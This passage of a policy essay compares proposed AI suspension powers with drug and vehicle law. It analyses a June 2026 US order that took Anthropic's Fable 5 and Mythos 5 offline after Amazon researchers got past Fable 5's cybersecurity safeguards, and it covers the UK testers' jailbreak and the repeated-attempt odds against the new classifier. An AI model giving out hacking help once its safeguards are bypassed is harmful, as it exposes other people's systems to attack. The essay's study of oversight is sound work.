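- Its evaluator isn't sufficiently independent or qualified.
- Its evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
- Its own risk assessment or the independent evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm from its models, even with their safeguards.

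The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek restrictions on models already in use. Most of these grounds resemble the FDA's grounds for withdrawing a drug over a neglected study, and the agency wouldn't need to show that a disaster is imminent.

Anthropic also lists possible safeguards against abuse of this power. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing remedies itself, although in an emergency it could act first, and its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another safeguard, which has a serious drawback, would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. If government testers found the pathogen jailbreak but the developer and its evaluator still rated the risk as low, the agency couldn't act directly on its testers' finding. It would have to argue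 that the evaluator was unqualified or short of time, which might not be true.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

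Evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. They would register with the department but wouldn't need a license. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In the newsletter Transformer, Shakeel Hashim criticized the draft for lacking standards for evaluators and making it difficult to block a model. Bullock warned that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite that part, but it didn't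 announce a change to the court requirement or the rules for evaluators.

The case for requiring a court order is stronger than critics allow. US consumer-product law has a similar rule for imminent hazards, and waiting a few days usually adds little risk. A judge would also be a useful check on an administration that keeps its testing standards secret. The problem is that the draft, as reported, also sets a very high threshold and makes no exception for the rare cases in which hours matter. Anthropic's June framework suggested provisional orders for such cases.

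The draft also seems to drop the grounds for action that didn't require an emergency. In June, Anthropic proposed that an agency might act when a developer skipped an evaluation or hired an unqualified evaluator. It also suggested exploring licenses for evaluators. The critics can fairly cite these earlier proposals against Anthropic, though a company may have good political reasons to ask Congress for less than it would accept.

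### The nearest drug and vehicle counterparts

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Nearest counterpart | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Withdrawal of a drug no longer shown to be safe | Doesn't put the burden of proof on the maker |
| EU interim measures | In force | Imminent hazard in drug law | Need an apparent breach of the Act |
| US voluntary framework | In use, unpublished | The FDA's informal requests to drug companies | No statutory power to withdraw behind it |
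| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Imminent hazard | No ordinary procedure follows the suspension |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Imminent hazard, plus a vehicle safety standard | Depends on an incident that the rules cover |
| Senate talks | Stalled in September | FDA refusal to approve a drug | May not reach models already released |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | Drug approval | Applies above a level of computing power |
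| Anthropic's June framework | Company proposal | Withdrawal of a drug over missing studies or danger | Agency might not be able to use its own view of the risk |
| Anthropic's October draft | Company draft, under revision | Imminent hazard | A judge decides |

The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's October draft borrow drug law's emergency test for withdrawal but none of its ordinary tests. In drug law, an emergency suspension leads to a hearing on whether the drug should ever return. Under the FRONTIER Act, when a suspension ended, the government could only renew it or let the model return. It couldn't start a slower case in which the developer had to answer serious questions about safety.

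Slow harm would be the hardest to deal with, such as the deaths from the General Motors ignition switch, which happened one crash at a time. The thresholds in Anthropic's draft mirror California's, which count the victims of a single incident. If a faulty model killed as many people in separate incidents, the government could never use the draft's power against it. Officials would be tempted to describe an old and gradual danger as imminent, and a court that accepted this would weaken the limit on that power for every later order.

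## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

The US government based its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models on export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign rivals. The order took effect within hours and lasted less than three weeks. The case is a useful test of the drug and vehicle rules, although many accounts of the decisive hours come from unnamed people on either side.

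### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked many cybersecurity requests, including some that were probably harmless. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted members of Project Glasswing for defensive work.

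On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, told administration officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic instead described a 1 p.m. call in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

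At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model "until further notice," and violations could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

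Over the next two weeks Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign nationals who worked for them or for Anthropic. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and it came back the next day. By then the public had been without it for about 18 days, after three days of use.

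### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain exports, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China.

Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation on items at unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the second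 power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The order fits neither power well. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on that ground. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice steps for using the emerging-technology power (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order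 had gone through no interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad types a question into Fable 5. Export rules cover sending an item out of the country and also "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Under these rules, an engineer in California who gives secret chip designs to a Chinese colleague has exported them to China. A Fable 5 user, however, receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the servers.

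The department's past statements support the doubters. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department declined in a 2016 rule to treat merely potential access to technology as a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

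The government has two possible replies. The first is that a rival could ask a model enough questions to train an imitation on its answers, a technique called distillation, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, raises the second possibility, that particular answers are exports. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not just dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thinks the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't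 block such answers to justify so broad a ban.

The case for the order was stronger for foreign employees who could access the weights, since giving someone the weights looks much more like releasing technology. But applying the order to them could block some of the people best able to repair the model from accessing it.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not have covered ordinary chatbot use, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Few companies would risk criminal penalties by relying on that reading, and Anthropic didn't. It also didn't challenge the order in court. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada and an Anthropic customer, sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments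 on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court therefore ruled on the order. The objections to it look strong, particularly for ordinary users, who had no access to the model weights.

### A grave failure or a minor finding

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, set out the administration's case in a June 13 post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's full hacking abilities. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or pull the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls and wanted to lift them once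 the company had patched the fault. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks presented all this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so the account is secondhand, though from a well-connected source.

Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that a demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government held every company to this standard.

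By June 30 Anthropic had retested the findings in Amazon's report and found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic hadn't mentioned exploit code in its first statement, so the finding was somewhat more serious than that statement suggested.

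Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, gave the closest thing to an independent assessment of Amazon's report, though Anthropic had shown it to her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 other security executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Many of them had probably not read the report, so their letter is better evidence of how useful the model was to defenders than of how serious the jailbreak was.

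SC Media reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, independently found a jailbreak for the launch version of Fable 5 within a few hours. It worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and after about two days the testers had extended it to multi-step malicious tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if attackers could easily get past safeguards like Fable 5's, the danger might be large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology.

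Anthropic and the administration were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's retest covered what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, which seems to have been nothing unusual. The administration was worried about what someone else might get, because Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached that level. Both claims can be true, and settling the matter would require testing whether Amazon's method, pushed further, unlocks abilities that other models lack. Anthropic reports that the method exposed none, and the government has published no test results.

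The alleged refusal is also murky. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company never refused to fix anything. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Most likely, Anthropic declined to remove the model at short notice on evidence it hadn't seen, and officials took this as a refusal to deal with the problem. Several other claims rest on one side's word:

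| Claim | Who makes it | The other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government tested Fable 5 before release and approved it | A person close to Anthropic | The June 2 executive order disclaims any approval requirement |
| Anthropic brushed off the first warnings | Unnamed people close to the administration | A source close to Anthropic denies it |
| A China-linked group may have reached Mythos | A person whom Semafor doesn't name | Anthropic says officials didn't raise this in the jailbreak talks |
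| The government made its own risk evaluation before the order | Kessler, to a House committee | Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence |

Some commentators suspected that the order was revenge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had blacklisted the company. The defense secretary publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection, and even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a punishment or a sound decision that was badly timed.

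### The signal and the legal test

Amazon's report was a safety signal, and it arrived two days after release, which is unusually quick by drug standards. Under drug or vehicle rules, the next step would have been an investigation. NHTSA, for instance, asks the manufacturer for its records and explanation before deciding anything. Here, the order came about a day after the report. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on "a phone call", and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office. In a day, CAISI could have confirmed that Amazon's method worked, but it could hardly have determined how far an attacker could take it.

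The military-intelligence rule tests who might obtain a technology, not whether a product is too dangerous to sell. The closest test in drug law is imminent hazard, which the court in the phenformin case defined as a substantial likelihood of serious harm before the ordinary procedure could finish. The public evidence doesn't show that likelihood. Nobody has reported a victim, and if Anthropic's retest is right, attackers could already do what Amazon's researchers did.

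Officials could more easily have met the lower standard for vaccines, under which the FDA needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a product is unsafe. The report would probably also have raised "serious questions" in the sense of the Baytril case, and Anthropic would then have had to prove that its safeguards held. But a drug facing such questions stays on sale during the proceedings, and the standard assumes that the drug was already approved. Fable 5 had, at most, an informal clearance that nobody in government has confirmed.

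The government would probably have lost under vehicle law. A safeguard that testers can bypass is a plausible defect, particularly after the British result. But a few bypasses by experts in the first days aren't clearly a "significant number of failures", and Anthropic could have replied that rival models' safeguards fail too.

### Alternatives and milder measures

The FDA would have compared Fable 5 with the other models people could use and considered what users would lose without it. Lutnick gave no such comparison in the letter. The four House members asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard, but the only detailed comparison published is Anthropic's retest. It suggests that Fable 5's marginal risk was close to zero for what Amazon's researchers found. The retest is much less reassuring about the underlying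 abilities, because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Most users lost little, because they had had the new model for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. Security teams lost more, because they were using Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls its strongest cybersecurity model, to protect other people's systems. A drug reviewer would have weighed that loss separately, as the health secretary did for the few patients who still needed phenformin.

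The secretary in that case also had to consider whether something short of suspension would protect the public. For Fable 5, Anthropic could perhaps have sent every cybersecurity request to a weaker model until it had a better fix, or limited the model to vetted customers. The government first asked the company to act voluntarily, as the FDA did with the gene therapy Elevidys, whose maker also refused at first. According to Sacks, the request included the milder option of a repair, but the company says officials wanted the models taken offline within 90 minutes, which is far too short to train and test a new classifier.

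On paper, the order was itself milder than a withdrawal, because Americans could have kept using both models. But nationality is a poor guide to danger. An American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5, while a Canadian hospital trying to secure its network would have lost it. The order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was already limited to vetted partners. (The letter makes more sense if officials feared the underlying abilities in anyone's hands abroad.)

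The models' return was handled more sensibly. The more dangerous one came back first because the government knew who would be using it, and a REMS can keep a risky drug available in the same way. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). A similar order in future might therefore not force a worldwide shutdown, though users would have to prove their nationality to Anthropic.

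### Notice, reasons and a hearing

The speed of the order had a precedent in drug regulation. The FDA suspended the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq one day after asking its maker to stop distribution. But in its letter, the FDA described the illnesses behind the decision, and an official published a memo that outsiders could check. Lutnick's letter didn't mention cybersecurity, and it was confidential until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

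The official reason also differed from the one Sacks gave. Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, while Sacks said the company wouldn't fix a broken safeguard. Diversion calls for tighter checks on customers, whereas a broken safeguard calls for a better classifier. The government had good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but it could have given Anthropic the details in confidence on the first day.

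Drug law would also have given the company a hearing after the suspension, and the Supreme Court's ruling on suspended racehorse trainers requires such a hearing to be prompt. Lutnick offered only the chance to apply for a license, and negotiations took the place of a hearing. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

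The negotiations were faster than almost any hearing, but no neutral person heard the evidence, customers had no say, and the outcome depended on how well a few people got on. A smaller developer, without a co-founder who could get a meeting with the Commerce Secretary, might have waited much longer.

A short suspension followed by a court decision would have suited the facts better. No one has reported that Amazon's method was circulating in public, so the danger from waiting a few days was probably modest. But at least six companies had contacted officials, and the method might not have stayed secret for long. A three-day emergency order would have covered that risk. The government would have had to show a judge its evidence by June 15 or let the models return. Even the FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced six weeks later, would allow suspensions much longer than three days.

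### What Anthropic had to do to get the models back

The June 12 letter set no conditions for return, but officials later described two different conditions. Sacks wanted the jailbreak patched, which Anthropic could do by repairing a classifier. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). That work was largely outside Anthropic's control.

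When Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for its approved users on June 26, he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also reserved the right to change the list of users at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) couldn't establish how the company had met the government's concerns. The terms of June 30 are clearer. According to a letter that Reuters saw and that Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarizes, Anthropic agreed to do the following:

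- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company separately promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks.

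The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This is the company's own figure and covers only one technique. An attacker could also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which passes 50% after 69 attempts and reaches 63% after 100. Anthropic says the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors accounts for patterns of misuse, which should make dozens of attempts risky.

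The new classifier inconveniences honest users because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and sends them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed this but gave no figure for the increase. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even before the order, Fable 5 had fallen back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in one benchmark index. That figure is only a rough guide, since benchmark tasks aren't typical requests. A regulator would have needed the same measurement before and after the change to decide whether the repair was proportionate.

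Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. This is possible, since strong safeguards can still have one serious gap. But only Anthropic has reported CAISI's verdict, and it didn't say how many attacks CAISI tried or how many succeeded.

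The drugs Lotronex and Tysabri returned to the market on terms that any doctor could read, and a modern REMS also sets dates for the maker to report whether the restrictions work. Fable 5 returned without published terms or a review date. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, so Fable 5 now has something like an approval. But if new evidence emerges, nobody outside the government and Anthropic will be able to compare it with the evidence behind that approval.

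### Fast to remove, fast to restore

Fable 5 went offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter. The emergency removal of phenformin took six months from petition to the end of general sales, and the FDA withdrew Makena 914 days after proposing to do so. There were also no copies of Fable 5 to trace, because no user had one.

Restoring the model was nearly as easy. Anthropic still had the weights, so it could switch Fable 5 back on within a day of the government's decision, though its cloud partners needed longer. By contrast, Ixchiq never regained its license, and Cruise never regained its driverless permits. A government can reasonably suspend a product this easy to restore on thinner evidence than it would need to take away a medicine. That argument depends on the suspension being short, but the June order had no end date. It ended quickly because both sides wanted a deal.

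Some effects of the 18-day order outlasted it, and it could influence releases for years. Gizmodo reports that President Trump refused a British request for an exemption, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes alarm among European politicians about relying on American AI. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary review process.

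This episode does not show whether the order prevented an attack. No disaster was reported, but even a very dangerous model would most likely not have caused one in 18 days. The order was also easy to carry out, because Anthropic controlled the weights, complied the same evening, and had customers who had managed without Fable 5 until that week. A model that hospitals had built into their records systems over a year would be much harder to switch off. A developer that fought the order in court would have tested the government's legal power, and one that had released its weights could not have recalled the copies other people had downloaded.
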